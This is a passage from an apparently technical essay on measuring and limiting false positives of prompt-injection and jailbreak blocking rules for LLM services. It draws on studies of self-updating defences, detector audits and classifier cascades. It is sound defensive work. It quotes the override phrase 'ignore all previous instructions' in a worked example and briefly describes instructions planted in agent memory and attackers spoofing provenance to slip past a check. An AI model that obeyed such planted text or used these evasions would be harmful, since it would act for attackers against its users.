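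Some defences that update themselves still rely on the model's judgement. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (Ruan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes HARD, a system that revises an agent's defences after attacks succeed. One part of it writes regexes that block dangerous tool calls, such as a command that deletes system libraries. Its instructions tell the model to ask itself, before finalising a rule, "would this match a benign task?", and to narrow the rule if so. No program tests the rule on benign tasks at this stage. The researchers score the defended agent on 25 benign tasks, but HARD doesn't use the scores to accept or reject rules.

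It is also unclear whether HARD learns from harm to legitimate work. According to the main text, the cases that lead to a revision include ones where the agent fails at the user's task, but according to the appendix, only successful attacks lead to one.

When HARD revised only the blocking rules, the agent completed 92% to 96% of the benign tasks, which was no worse than without a defence. The instruction may be enough for rules about specific dangerous commands, which harmless tasks seldom need. But there were 25 tasks, so each counts for four percentage points, and the test could easily miss a small loss.

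Ruan and colleagues tested a version that revised both the blocking rules and a written security policy. The tasks were legitimate, but an attacker had planted instructions in the agent's memory. Without a defence, the agent scored 57.8% for completing what the user wanted. When GPT-5.5 wrote the revisions, the score fell to 7.2%, although the agent still completed 94.9% of tasks that involved no attack. With three other models writing the revisions, the score was between 74% and 86%. The experiment didn't separate the policy from the blocking rules, so the policy may have caused the drop instead of the rules. A test with only attack-free tasks would have missed the drop. A service whose users ask it to summarise e-mails or web pages should therefore also test legitimate requests that come with hostile text.

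Hu and Hooi (2026), in *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, store their rules as sentences. When a judging model classifies a jailbreak as successful, another step describes the jailbreak's method and adds a rule for refusing requests that use it. The program removes duplicates and keeps at most four rules for each type of attack, but it doesn't test new rules on benign prompts before storing them.

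Harmless prompts are protected later, when a model labels each incoming prompt as benign or as a type of attack. No rules apply to prompts labeled benign, and at most two apply to any other prompt. A broad rule can therefore do little damage as long as the labels are right. But hard benign prompts are the most likely to be mislabeled, and a broad rule is then more likely to block them than a narrow one.

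Hu and Hooi checked for side effects with multiple-choice academic questions and school mathematics problems. Accuracy dropped by at most 2.3 percentage points compared with the undefended models. This result is weak evidence about false positives, because such questions rarely resemble a jailbreak. They also used XSTest, a set of safe prompts that sound unsafe, and report that refusals did not increase as the store of rules grew. XSTest is a better test, but it measures the finished system, so it can't keep a bad rule out of the store.

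None of these studies asks the model about false positives and then compares the same rules with and without a gate that measures them, so we don't know how many bad rules asking prevents. Asking takes little effort and can improve the first draft. Peng and colleagues also told Claude at the outset to avoid false positives, but they still ran every regex on benign prompts.

### What the benign set needs

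A gate can find false positives only among the prompts in its benign set, so the set needs hard prompts as well as ordinary ones.

Benign test prompts should come from the service's own traffic, where customers allow it, and should include the fixed templates that programs send. One copy of each template is enough to show whether a rule wrongly blocks it.

A sample drawn only from traffic that the service has answered leaves out the harmless prompts that existing rules block, which are the most likely to match a new rule of the same kind. The provider should add blocked prompts to the sample once a reviewer has found them harmless.

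The set should also include prompts as long as the ones users send. A regex usually searches the whole text, so a long document gives it more chances to match by accident. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rule's words occur together about once in every 100,000 words of harmless text. A 200-word prompt then has a 0.2% chance of matching, but a pasted document of 20,000 words has a chance of about 18%. This rule would pass a test that used only short questions, but would then block many harmless long documents, such as contracts that customers upload.

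Hard benign prompts need to suit the rule being tested. To find them, an analyst can search stored prompts for each of the rule's words separately and look at how people use them. Analysts can also write examples, but prompts written by the same few people tend to be similar, which may be why Shire and Kim's retraining hardly helped with public prompts.

Each language and trade the service supports needs its own benign prompts, because the same word can be suspicious in one setting and routine in another. A rule against "bypass" would flag prompts from heart surgeons, electricians and town planners, and a rule against "override" would flag lawyers who write that one clause overrides another. Translating English prompts, as Cisco does, quickly covers more languages. But translated prompts keep the subjects and tidy spelling of the originals, so they lack the mistakes native speakers make,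 such as typing a request in the wrong keyboard layout.

Swanda and colleagues point out that benign test data is unworkable if its labelling error rate is higher than the desired false-positive rate. Suppose a provider allows a false-positive rate of 0.1% and has 10,000 prompts labelled benign, 30 of which are really attacks (invented numbers again). A rule that catches 20 of those attacks and no harmless prompts appears to have a false-positive rate of 0.2%, so the gate rejects it. If the gate allows no benign matches, as in Rapid Response and Trident, a single mislabelled attack can get a good rule rejected.

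The opposite error, labeling a harmless prompt as an attack, is harder to notice because the prompt is then left out of the benign set and can't count against any rule. Such errors are likely when an older filter supplied the labels, because it mislabels the harmless prompts that look most like attacks. A new rule with the same weakness then appears to make no mistakes, and blocking those prompts even counts in its favor.

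Cisco combines labels from several language models, human reviewers, signature matches and the original datasets. Its reviewers start with borderline cases and customer prompts that the system has flagged. For a single rule, much less reading may be enough. Someone should read every matching prompt labelled benign, to find mislabelled attacks, and a sample of the matching prompts labelled as attacks, to find mislabelled harmless prompts.

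### Reporting results by group

A single false-positive rate for the whole benign set depends heavily on how the provider assembled it. The table shows an invented result for one rule on 10,000 benign prompts, with security prompts deliberately over-represented.

| Group | Prompts in the set | Prompts matched | False-positive rate | Share of live benign traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests in English | 6,000 | 0 | 0% | 80% |
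| Everyday requests in other languages | 2,000 | 0 | 0% | 15% |
| Programming | 1,000 | 4 | 0.4% | 4.5% |
| Security | 1,000 | 60 | 6% | 0.5% |
| Whole set | 10,000 | 64 | 0.64% | 100% |

The rate of 0.64% is a poor forecast for live traffic because a tenth of the set concerns security, compared with one live prompt in 200. A better estimate weights each group's rate by its share of traffic:

estimated live false-positive rate = sum over all groups of (share of traffic × false-positive rate in the group)

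For this rule, the result is 4.5% × 0.4% + 0.5% × 6%, or about 0.05%. That is less than a tenth of the unweighted rate, and a gate with an overall limit of 0.1% would let the rule block prompts. But the rule would then block about one in 17 harmless prompts about security. The weighted rate is useful for predicting the number of complaints, but it shows almost nothing about who will make them.

An overall limit is also easy to meet by accident. If the provider adds 90,000 everyday prompts to the set and the rule matches none of them, the unweighted rate falls from 0.64% to 0.064%, even though the rule hasn't changed. A limit for each group prevents this, because extra everyday prompts don't change the rate for the security group.

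The same problem affects published results. Pooling Li and Zhao's general and security passages would give Llama 3 with SecAlign a refusal rate of 25%, which would be inaccurate for either kind alone.

The provider can group the test prompts by language, subject, customer, length or source. Source matters because two sets of hard prompts can give very different results, as they did for ProtectAI's detector in Shire and Kim's benchmark. Very small groups have too few prompts for a reliable rate, but the list of matched prompts is still useful. An analyst who reads the 60 security prompts in the example may find that most quote the attack to ask about it. If narrowing the rule would also let real attacks through, the provider can have the rule send matching prompts to a slower classifier instead of blocking them.

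## What the tests prove when many rules are combined

Testing each rule separately gives a range for the combined false-positive rate but not its exact value, because the separate results don't show how many benign prompts trigger more than one rule.

### The limits on the pooled rate

The pooled rate can't be lower than the highest rate of any single rule, since the set blocks everything that this rule blocks. It also can't exceed the sum of all the rates. The sum counts a prompt once for every rule that matches it, while the pooled rate counts each prompt only once. For k rules with false-positive rates f₁ to fₖ:

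largest single rate ≤ pooled false-positive rate ≤ f₁ + f₂ + … + fₖ

For 50 rules with a rate of 0.1% each, the pooled rate depends on how the rules overlap. Statisticians call its upper limit the union bound.

| Overlap between the 50 rules | Pooled false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| All match the same benign prompts | 0.1% |
| They match independently of each other | 1 − 0.999⁵⁰ = 4.9% |
| No two match the same benign prompt | 5% |

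Independent rules match almost as many benign prompts in total as rules with no overlap, because two rules with such low rates rarely match the same prompt by chance. The pooled rate is well below the sum of the separate rates only if the rules tend to match the same prompts. Rules against variants of one attack may do so, since they look for similar words. A provider that knows only the separate rates should plan for their sum, which is the worst case.

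The provider can measure the overlap if it has the result for every test prompt. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) published such results for their own system, CASCADE, in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*. CASCADE screens text for applications using the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect language models to outside tools. They ran two configurations on the same 5,000 texts, of which 1,521 were benign. The first used 93 regexes and a list of suspicious terms. The second used a different set of rules, compared each text with stored examples and combined the results into a decision.

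The first configuration flagged 92 benign texts (6.0%) and the second flagged 178 (11.7%). The second stopped flagging 57 of the original 92 and flagged 143 others, a net increase of 86, so the two had only 35 false positives in common. If a provider ran both and acted on a flag from either, it would flag 235 benign texts, or 15.5%. That rate would be 11.7% if the false positives overlapped as much as possible, 17.8% if they didn't overlap at all, and 17.0% if the detectors were independent, so the actual overlap would reduce false positives only slightly.

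A provider should check that rates count the same outcome before adding them. In the first configuration, a flag blocks the text, while in the second, almost every flag sends the text to a human reviewer. The second configuration denied only 23 benign texts (1.5%) outright.

### What a test with no matches proves

Suppose a rule matches none of n benign prompts. If its true false-positive rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the test rules out every rate for which that chance is below 5%. The highest rate it doesn't rule out is

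upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A rule that matches none of 300 test prompts could therefore still match 1% of benign prompts, and showing that it matches fewer than 0.1% takes about 3,000 test prompts without a match.

Medical researchers use the same approximation when no patient in a trial had a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for trials with more than 30 patients, but warns that observing no side effects doesn't show that a treatment is harmless. It advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects, how many patients they studied and for how long. A provider should likewise ask whether its test included the prompts that a rule was likely to match.

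If the rule matches x prompts instead of none, the exact upper limit is the rate p at which x or fewer matches would have a 5% chance:

sum for i = 0 to x of C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i prompts from n. A spreadsheet's inverse beta function solves the equation, with a probability of 0.95 and the parameters x + 1 and n − x.

| Benign prompts matched | Upper limit if the test has 3,000 prompts | Prompts needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
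|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 3,000 |
| 1 | 0.16% | 4,700 |
| 2 | 0.21% | 6,300 |
| 5 | 0.35% | 10,500 |
| 10 | 0.56% | 17,000 |

These limits are one-sided because a gate depends only on how high the rate might be. For a two-sided 95% interval, the provider allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. The invented rule at the end of the previous section matched 60 of 1,000 security prompts, which gives an interval of 4.6% to 7.7%. It also matched 4 of 1,000 programming prompts, which gives an interval of 0.1% to 1.0%.

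That rule matched none of the test's 6,000 everyday prompts in English or 2,000 in other languages, so the one-sided upper limits on its match rate are 0.05% for English and 0.15% for other languages. These two groups make up 95% of traffic, so they could add up to 0.06 percentage points to the estimated live rate of 0.05%, more than doubling it. Both rates are unlikely to be at their upper limits, but a provider that allows at most 0.1% would need to test more everyday prompts to be sure the rule stays within that.

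The calculation also assumes that the test prompts are independent random draws from the traffic in question. Near-copies are not independent. In the CASCADE corpus, almost two thirds of the texts are made by placing another text inside one of five fixed wrappers, and many texts are exact duplicates. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş traced the copies to their sources and concluded that the 5,000 texts amount to at most 1,286 independent ones. If a benign set of 5,000 prompts had the same structure and a rule matched none of them, a cautious provider would claim only that the rate is below 0.23% (3/1,286), rather than below 0.06% (3/5,000).

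The copies in this corpus also made the false-positive rate look lower. CASCADE's second configuration flagged 21.2% of a group of benign texts on their own, but only 3.2% of the same texts inside a wrapper. On distinct texts without wrappers, its false-positive rate was 21.1%, compared with the headline figure of 11.7%.

The corpus has labelling errors too. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş read eight randomly chosen prompts from the 143 new false positives. Four were ordinary questions, including one about repairing a cracked pipe, but one was a request for software to hijack a vehicle, mislabelled as benign. For labels supplied by a language model, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, propose having people label a small sample to estimate how often the model is wrong, then allowing for those errors in the statistical test.

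### A false-positive budget for 50 rules

Suppose a provider wants a set of 50 rules to block at most 0.5% of benign prompts. It can divide this limit equally and allow each rule to block up to 0.01% of them. By the union bound, the set then blocks at most 0.5%, however the rules overlap.

Showing that one rule meets its share takes about 30,000 benign prompts with no matches. Showing it for all 50 takes more, because a rule whose rate is just over the limit has a 5% chance of passing such a test by luck. If all 50 rules were like that, two or three would pass on average. To keep the chance of even one wrong pass below 5%, the provider has to allow each rule only a 0.1% chance, which is 5% divided by 50. The factor of 3 is specific to 95% confidence, but *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a commentary on early clinical trials, gives an expression for zero events that works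 at other levels too. Here the number of prompts is

n = ln(50/0.05) ÷ 0.0001 ≈ 69,000

The provider can use the same 69,000 prompts for every rule, but a rule passes only if it matches none of them. Many good rules would fail. A rule that matches 0.001% of benign prompts, a tenth of its limit, has about a 50% chance of matching at least one prompt in the test. Allowing a few matches would require a larger test.

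The provider can instead test the finished set as a single rule that matches whenever any of its 50 rules matches. The limit is then 0.5%, and about 600 prompts with no matches are enough. This test measures the overlap directly, so it doesn't need the union bound.

With only 600 prompts, a set of rules that makes some mistakes but is still within budget will often fail the test. A set with a true rate of 0.3% would match at least one of the 600 prompts, and so fail, about 84% of the time. With 5,000 prompts, the provider can accept up to 16 matches and still conclude that the rate is below 0.5%. The same set would then pass about two-thirds of the time, and a set with a true rate of 0.2% would pass about 97% of the time.

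The separate tests use hard benign prompts to find bad rules. A rule that blocks 1% of benign prompts will almost certainly match some of 3,000 test prompts. The test of all the rules together measures how the service affects its users, so its prompts should be a random sample of live benign traffic. A provider that also wants to protect a small group, such as security analysts, needs a separate random sample of that group's benign prompts.

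Testing rules separately, even with good results, shows little about how often a large set of them will flag benign inputs. Each of the 8,648 malware rules that Saul and colleagues kept in Trident had matched none of 7,006 benign programs. For a single rule chosen in advance, this result would show that the rule flags less than about 0.04% of benign programs. The union bound adds up this limit for all 8,648 rules, and the total is far above 100%, so it gives no information about the whole set. Together, the rules later flagged 1.6% of benign programs. If no two rules had flagged the same program, the average rule would have flagged only one benign program in about 540,000, and a test on 7,006 programs has almost no chance of catching such a rule.

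*Separating Detection Authority from Enforcement Authority in LLM Security*, an article by the pseudonymous developer hacker792559 (2026), gives a smaller example. It reports a pooled false-positive rate of 3.6% for llm-trust-guard, an open-source prompt filter with 174 regexes. If no two regexes matched the same benign prompt, each would match about 0.02% of benign prompts on average, and a typical one would have a better than even chance of matching none in a test of 3,000. The package caught 8.7% of 1,000 real jailbreaks, so a jailbreak was only about 2.4 times as likely as a benign prompt to trigger it. These figures are only a rough guide, because the package also contains other detectors and the article doesn't clearly separate their effects from those of the regexes.

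### Why the final test needs fresh prompts

Together, Trident's rules also matched none of the 7,006 benign programs. By the 3/n rule, their combined false-positive rate should have been below 0.04%, but in later months it was almost 40 times as high. Changes in the programs over time may explain some of this increase. But the original result was certain in advance, because the researchers had discarded every rule that matched one of those programs. The 3/n rule works only if nobody used the test data to choose the rules.

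Milder selection also distorts the result. Suppose an analyst writes five versions of a rule, each with a true match rate of 0.1% on benign prompts, and keeps one that matches none of 3,000 benign test prompts. Each version has a 5% chance of passing. If the versions match unrelated prompts, the chance that at least one passes is 23%. Versions of the same rule usually match some of the same prompts, so the real chance is lower, but still more than 5%.

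Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, call this problem the winner's curse. It arises when developers try many instructions for a language model on the same questions and report the best score. To get a fairer estimate, Zhang and colleagues fix a shortlist of candidate instructions, then repeatedly split a separate set of questions into two parts, using one to weight the candidates and the other to score the result. In experiments with eleven open-weight models on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, this method sometimes changed whether the tuned instructions appeared better than the default.

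Test data can become unreliable even if an analyst uses it only to confirm findings from other data. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated training and test sets of 10,000 examples each, with 10,000 random attributes per example and randomly assigned labels, so any classifier would be right half the time on fresh data. Their simulated analyst looked for attributes that were correlated with the label in the training set and kept only those with a similar correlation in the test set. A classifier built from 500 of these attributes scored over 63% on both sets.

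Each check against the test set had let through attributes that fit it by chance. A gate has the same problem when an analyst uses the matched benign prompts to repair a rule. Testing the rule again on those prompts will show that it improved on them, but not whether it still blocks other harmless prompts.

Providers could draw a fresh test sample for every release, but they can also reuse one safely for a limited time. In *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019) calculated how large a test set must be if developers use it to check a series of model versions. A single test needs about 46,000 labelled examples to measure accuracy to within one percentage point with 99.99% reliability. Testing 32 versions requires 63,000 examples if the developers never see the results, and about 157,000 if they learn after each test whether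 the version passed.

The difference comes from the number of possible sequences of results. If developers don't see the results, the 32 versions don't depend on the test set, and the allowed chance of error has to be split across 32 tests. If they do see them, each pass or fail can lead to a different next version. After H tests there are up to 2ᴴ possible sequences, and the allowed chance of error has to be split across all of them.

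The same argument gives the size of a reusable test for the set of 50 rules. Suppose the provider wants to use one sample for 12 monthly releases, with a limit of 0.5%, no matches allowed and 95% confidence over the whole year:

- If rule writers see no results until the year is over, n = ln(12/0.05) ÷ 0.005, or about 1,100 prompts.
- If they learn only whether each release passed, n = ln(2¹²/0.05) ÷ 0.005, or about 2,300 prompts.

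Neither number can be relied on once an analyst has read the matched prompts, because a list of prompts contains far more information than a pass or fail result. Renggli and colleagues' system raises an alarm when a test set reaches its planned number of uses, and developers may then use the old set in their own work. A provider could similarly move its old final sample into the set for testing individual rules and replace it with a new sample from recent traffic.

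Dwork and colleagues proposed another solution, Thresholdout, which limits what analysts learn from the test data. If the training and test results are close, the analyst learns only that they agree. Otherwise, the analyst gets an answer with random noise added. In their experiment with random labels, this prevented the false accuracy of 63%.

Reusing test sets has done less harm in ordinary machine-learning research than the theory might suggest. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) reviews studies in which researchers built new versions of well-known test sets. Accuracy was lower on the new sets, but most models that did better on the old sets also did better on the new ones. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) suggests this may be because models trained for the same benchmark often make very similar predictions, which leaves them less opportunity to fit its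 random peculiarities.

This evidence is less reassuring for blocking rules. The earlier studies mainly found that the models' ranking stayed the same, but a provider needs to know the actual false-positive rate. Rule writers also see the individual prompts and edit the rules until none match, which fits the rules to the test much more closely than occasionally seeing a leaderboard score would.

Detailed results also make reusing a benchmark riskier. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) simulated an attacker who submits thousands of combinations of language models to a benchmark with several tasks and uses the feedback to build a final entry. They counted how often that entry came first on the reused questions but not on questions held back for comparison. This happened in 49% of trials, averaged over four benchmarks, when the attacker saw only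 new records in the overall score. It happened in 95% when the attacker saw the scores on each task for every entry that no earlier one had beaten on all tasks. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often this would happen without a deliberate attack.

It is therefore best to report results by language, subject and customer only for the separate tests, where analysts need them to find the bad rule. On the final sample, the provider can check whether each group stays within its limit but tell the rule writers only whether the whole release passed.

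The provider also has to repeat the final test when the set changes, since the result applies only to the rules tested. Between tests, the provider can add each new rule's limit to the pooled limit, because a new rule raises the pooled rate by at most its own rate. Suppose the last test showed a pooled rate below 0.3%, and the provider adds two rules that each matched none of 3,000 fresh prompts drawn at random from live benign traffic. Each rule adds 0.1%, which brings the pooled limit to 0.5%. That uses up the budget, so a third rule requires a new test of the whole set. This total is also less certain than a single test result, because it depends on three results with 95% confidence each, and the confidence in all three together may be as low as 85%.

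### How one rule can hide behind a low pooled rate

A set can pass the final test easily even though one of its rules is wrong a third of the time. Chu and Islam (2026), in *TWINGUARD-LITE*, give an example from medicine. TwinGuard-Lite is an experimental gateway for software that keeps a lasting record of a patient. It uses three checks to reject proposed updates to the record:

- The provenance check looks for updates from an unauthorised source.
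- The contradiction check looks for a drug that conflicts with one already in the record.
- The namespace check looks for information that belongs to another patient.

As with blocking rules, a single failed check is enough to reject an update. Chu and Islam tested the gateway on real intensive-care records with artificial attacks added, using 20 random selections of patients. The provenance and contradiction checks together caught 60.5% of attacks, the namespace check alone caught 30.0%, and the full gateway caught 90.5%, the sum of the two. The rates add up largely because of how Chu and Islam designed the attacks, nearly all of which violated only one of the two kinds of check.

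The false positives from the combined checks also nearly equal the sum of those from each check alone, but only because one check caused them all. Over the 20 selections, the gateway rejected harmless updates 187 times, always because the contradiction check flagged the same pair of heart drugs, amiodarone and digoxin. The false-positive rate is low or high depending on which updates the calculation includes.

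| Harmless updates included | Share rejected |
|---|---|
| All updates | 0.033% |
| Updates about medication | 0.31% |
| Updates naming any of the four drugs on the conflict list | 14.2% |
| Updates naming amiodarone or digoxin | 32.8% |

The first rate is far below a 0.5% budget, but a doctor who treats patients with these two drugs would have about a third of the relevant updates rejected. Some of these rejections could be serious mistakes, because doctors sometimes prescribe the drugs together on purpose, with a lower dose of digoxin.

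A provider can calculate a figure like the one in the last row for each blocking rule. For a rule that requires "override" and another condition, this would be the share of harmless prompts containing "override" that the rule blocks. If the share is high, the other condition does little to separate attacks from ordinary use, even if the word is rare in traffic.

The 187 rejections come from only eight patients, whose records appear in several of the random selections. The rates therefore describe this test well but are weak evidence about other hospitals. An interval that treated all the updates as independent would be much too narrow.

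TwinGuard-Lite also shows an exception to the rule that removing a check can't create false positives. When Chu and Islam ran the contradiction check without the provenance check, its false positives rose from 187 to 188. A false medication entry that the provenance check would have stopped got into the record and then conflicted with a later, genuine one. This can happen only if a rule's decision depends on earlier inputs. CASCADE had a similar dependence. Its blocking threshold changed after a warm-up period, so some identical texts received different decisions depending on when they arrived. Systems like these need to be tested with prompts in a realistic order, since the result for a prompt on its own may not hold in live traffic.

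Trained classifiers that can block prompts on their own can also use up a false-positive budget. In *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Punjabi audited five trained classifiers, including Meta's Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's moderation model. He paraphrased 150 benign prompts from XSTest and a similar collection, OR-Bench-Hard. At their default thresholds, the classifiers rejected between 5% and 92% of the paraphrases.

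Punjabi treats each decision as a statistical test of the hypothesis that the prompt is benign, so a false positive is a wrong rejection of that hypothesis. He assumes that a benign prompt and its paraphrases are interchangeable. The prompt's score is then equally likely to have any rank among the paraphrases' scores, so he can set a threshold for each prompt with a known error rate. With these thresholds, the false-positive rates fell to between 11% and 23%.

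But detection fell sharply. On JailbreakBench, a collection of attacks, the share that the classifiers caught fell from between 36% and 100% to between 10% and 42%. Four of the five caught only 10% to 14%, about the same rate at which they flagged the difficult benign prompts. This is probably because paraphrases of an attack also get high scores, so the attack doesn't stand out among them. The guarantee on false positives holds if the assumption is true, but under it most of these classifiers provide little protection against attacks.

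Such error rates can also increase when classifiers are combined. If a provider blocked every prompt that any of five classifiers flagged, and each classifier wrongly flagged 11% of difficult benign prompts, the provider would block between 11% and 55% of those prompts.

### Choosing rules by what they add

When a set exceeds its budget, the provider has to decide which rules to narrow or remove. The rule with the most false positives isn't always the best choice, because it may also catch attacks that no other rule does. A more useful measure is a rule's marginal value:

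marginal value = attacks that only this rule catches ÷ benign prompts that only this rule flags

"Only" here means that no other rule already in the set matches the prompt. The table shows three rules with invented results.

| Rule | Attacks caught | Benign prompts flagged | Attacks added to rule A | Benign prompts added to rule A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 6 | – | – |
| B | 58 | 8 | 3 | 7 |
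| C | 15 | 5 | 15 | 5 |

The provider starts with rule A, which has the best results on its own, catching ten attacks for every benign prompt it flags. It should add C next, even though B does better than C on its own (about seven attacks per benign prompt against three), because A already catches nearly all of B's attacks. Adding B would catch three more attacks with seven more false positives, whereas adding C would catch 15 more with five. The provider should then recalculate what each remaining rule would add to A and C together, and stop when the next rule would exceed the budget or isn't worth its false positives.

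To do this, the provider needs a record of every rule that matches each test prompt. Many filters stop at the first match, so they attribute each attack or false positive only to whichever matching rule runs first. If a rule adds no benign matches in the test, the provider should set its false-positive rate to the upper limit of about 3/n, not zero. Otherwise a rule with no observed false positives would seem infinitely valuable, even after a very small test.

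CASCADE's two configurations show how much the order of adding them can matter. Adding the second to the first would catch 1,223 more attacks and flag 143 more benign texts, or almost nine attacks per benign text. Adding the first to the second would catch only 50 more attacks and flag 57 more benign texts. A provider already using the second configuration would have little reason to add the first, even though the first has fewer false positives on its own.

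These ratios rank rules within one test, but they make every rule look better than it would in live traffic, where attacks are much rarer. In TwinGuard-Lite, the contradiction check stopped 144 attacks that no other check would have caught, but it also rejected 187 harmless updates. That is 1.3 harmless updates rejected per attack stopped, in a test where attacks made up 3.7% of updates. If attacks were a hundred times rarer but otherwise the same, the check would reject about 130 harmless updates for each attack it stopped. A provider should adjust the ratio for the share of attacks in its own traffic before deciding whether to keep a rule.

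A rule's low marginal value can also rise when another defence fails. Chu and Islam repeated their test with attackers who falsely labelled retrieved documents as coming from an authorised source. The provenance check could no longer stop these attacks, but the contradiction check still caught about 7% of them, roughly 470 additional attacks, with the same 187 rejections of harmless content. A provider that stops enforcing a rule because others cover the same attacks should therefore keep it running in shadow mode, so that it can tell from the rule's matches when attackers have found a way around the others.

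## Deciding which inputs to block, pass or escalate

A rule that gets through the false-positive gate may block prompts or only escalate them. In live traffic, the provider has to combine matches from many such rules with scores from trained classifiers and choose one action for each prompt.

### A decision table

The table assumes that every prompt goes through the rules and, unless a rule blocks it, through a general classifier that uses little compute. The provider uses the first row that applies.

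| What the fast checks find | Action | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A rule within its blocking limit matches | Block | Very few harmless prompts match it |
| A broader rule matches | Escalate | It catches reworded attacks but also ordinary text |
| The general classifier gives a high score | Escalate, unless tests on hard benign prompts justify blocking | Classifiers give some harmless prompts very high scores |
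| The general classifier gives a middling score | Escalate | Attacks and harmless prompts are hard to tell apart in this range |
| No rule matches and the score is low | Pass | Neither check has found signs of an attack |

Prompts that match no rule still need to go through the general classifier, because rules only catch attacks that somebody anticipated. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes GuardChain, a three-stage filter. Regexes look for typical injection phrases and shell commands, a small classifier runs on ordinary processors (CPUs), and a larger neural classifier runs on graphics processors (GPUs). The regexes caught one of 3,196 attacks in a test using datasets that the classifiers were not trained on.

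GuardChain also suggests why a broad rule should escalate prompts instead of blocking them. On a test set of 5,924 prompts from familiar collections, the CPU classifier had an F1 of 0.968 on its own and 0.909 with the regexes in front of it. Majhi and colleagues don't explain the drop, but false positives are the likely cause. If the regexes only blocked prompts and the classifier's own decisions stayed the same, the number of benign prompts blocked, out of 2,756, must have risen from 68 to between 480 and 630. The classifier couldn't correct these mistakes because it never received the prompts the regexes blocked.

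### How precise a rule must be to block

The provider can choose between the three actions by comparing their expected harm. Let p be the probability that a prompt is an attack, given what the fast checks found. For prompts that match a rule, p is the rule's precision in live traffic. Let a be the harm from letting an attack through, b the harm from blocking a benign prompt, and c the cost of one escalation. On the prompts in question, the slower classifier has recall r and false-positive rate f. The expected harm is

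- p × a for passing the prompt,
- (1 − p) × b for blocking it, and
- c + p × (1 − r) × a + (1 − p) × f × b for escalating it.

Suppose the slower classifier catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of benign prompts, and an escalation does a hundredth as much harm as a wrongly blocked prompt. If a missed attack does five times as much harm as a wrong block, escalation is the best choice when p, the probability that the prompt is an attack, is between 1.3% and 65%. If a missed attack does 100 times as much harm, the range is 0.07% to 8.6%. The provider should pass prompts below the range and block those above it.

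The next table applies these limits to the three invented versions of the rule against "ignore all previous instructions". Each row counts only prompts that no narrower version matches, so the shares of attacks are lower than the precision of the whole rules.

| Prompts that match | Share that are attacks | Best action if an attack is 5 times as harmful as a wrong block | Best action if it is 100 times as harmful |
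|---|---|---|---|
| The exact phrase | 89% | Block | Block |
| Only the second version or wider | 31% | Escalate | Block |
| Only the widest version | 0.4% | Pass | Escalate |

With the more harmful attack, direct blocking makes sense even at 31% because the slower classifier would miss a tenth of the attacks. If its recall were 99%, escalation would be better for any p up to 48%, and the second row would change to "escalate". The provider can only estimate a and b roughly, but the best use of a rule still depends partly on the slower classifier, so a provider that installs a better one should reconsider which rules may block.

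### How errors combine in a cascade

A cascade is a sequence of classifiers in which the cheap ones see all traffic and the costly ones see only what the cheap ones escalate. In the simplest kind, the system blocks a prompt only if both stages flag it:

false-positive rate of the cascade = f₁ × f₂

recall of the cascade = r₁ × r₂

Here f₁ and r₁ are the first stage's false-positive rate and recall on all traffic. The second stage's rates, f₂ and r₂, apply only to prompts the first stage flagged.

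Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 prompts a day, 100 of them attacks (all numbers are invented). Its rules flag 90 of the attacks and 2% of the benign prompts, or about 20,000. Blocking every flagged prompt would stop those 90 attacks but also reject about 20,000 benign prompts a day. If the rules instead escalate flagged prompts to a slower classifier that recognises 90% of the attacks it receives, the classifier blocks 81 attacks. If it errs on 1% of the benign prompts it receives, it also blocks about 200 of them. If it errs on 5%, because flagged prompts are harder to classify than ordinary ones, it blocks about 1,000.

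The slow classifier's error rate on the benign prompts that the rules flag can be much higher than its rate on all benign prompts, and testing can easily miss this. The difference arises when both stages tend to make mistakes on the same prompts, for example because both react to words such as "bypass". Suppose a system receives a million benign prompts a day. The rules flag 2% of them (20,000), and the slow classifier on its own would wrongly block 0.1% (1,000). If the two stages' mistakes are unrelated, the cascade blocks 0.1% of the 20,000, or 20 prompts a day. If all 1,000 of the slow classifier's mistakes are among the 20,000, its error rate on those is 5%, and the cascade blocks as many benign prompts as the slow classifier would alone.

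If the first stage can only pass or escalate prompts, and the slow classifier keeps the same threshold, the system can't wrongly block more prompts than the slow classifier would if it checked every prompt itself. A provider can therefore widen the escalation rules without exceeding that limit. Any rule that may block prompts directly adds its own false positives to the total.

To measure f₂, the provider must test the slow classifier on benign prompts that the first stage flagged. By the 3/n rule, the classifier must get 300 of these prompts right without a mistake to show that its error rate is below 1%. If the first stage flags 2% of benign prompts, finding 300 takes about 15,000 benign prompts from live traffic.

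GuardChain's neural classifier, Mamba-130M, wrongly flagged benign prompts at very different rates on two test sets. Its precision and recall on the familiar test set imply a rate of about 4%, but it wrongly flagged 42 of 100 benign prompts from a collection it had not been trained on. A team that tested only on familiar prompts would have underestimated the error rate on the others about tenfold. Neither set consists of prompts that a first stage had escalated, so neither result directly measures the error rate on escalated prompts.

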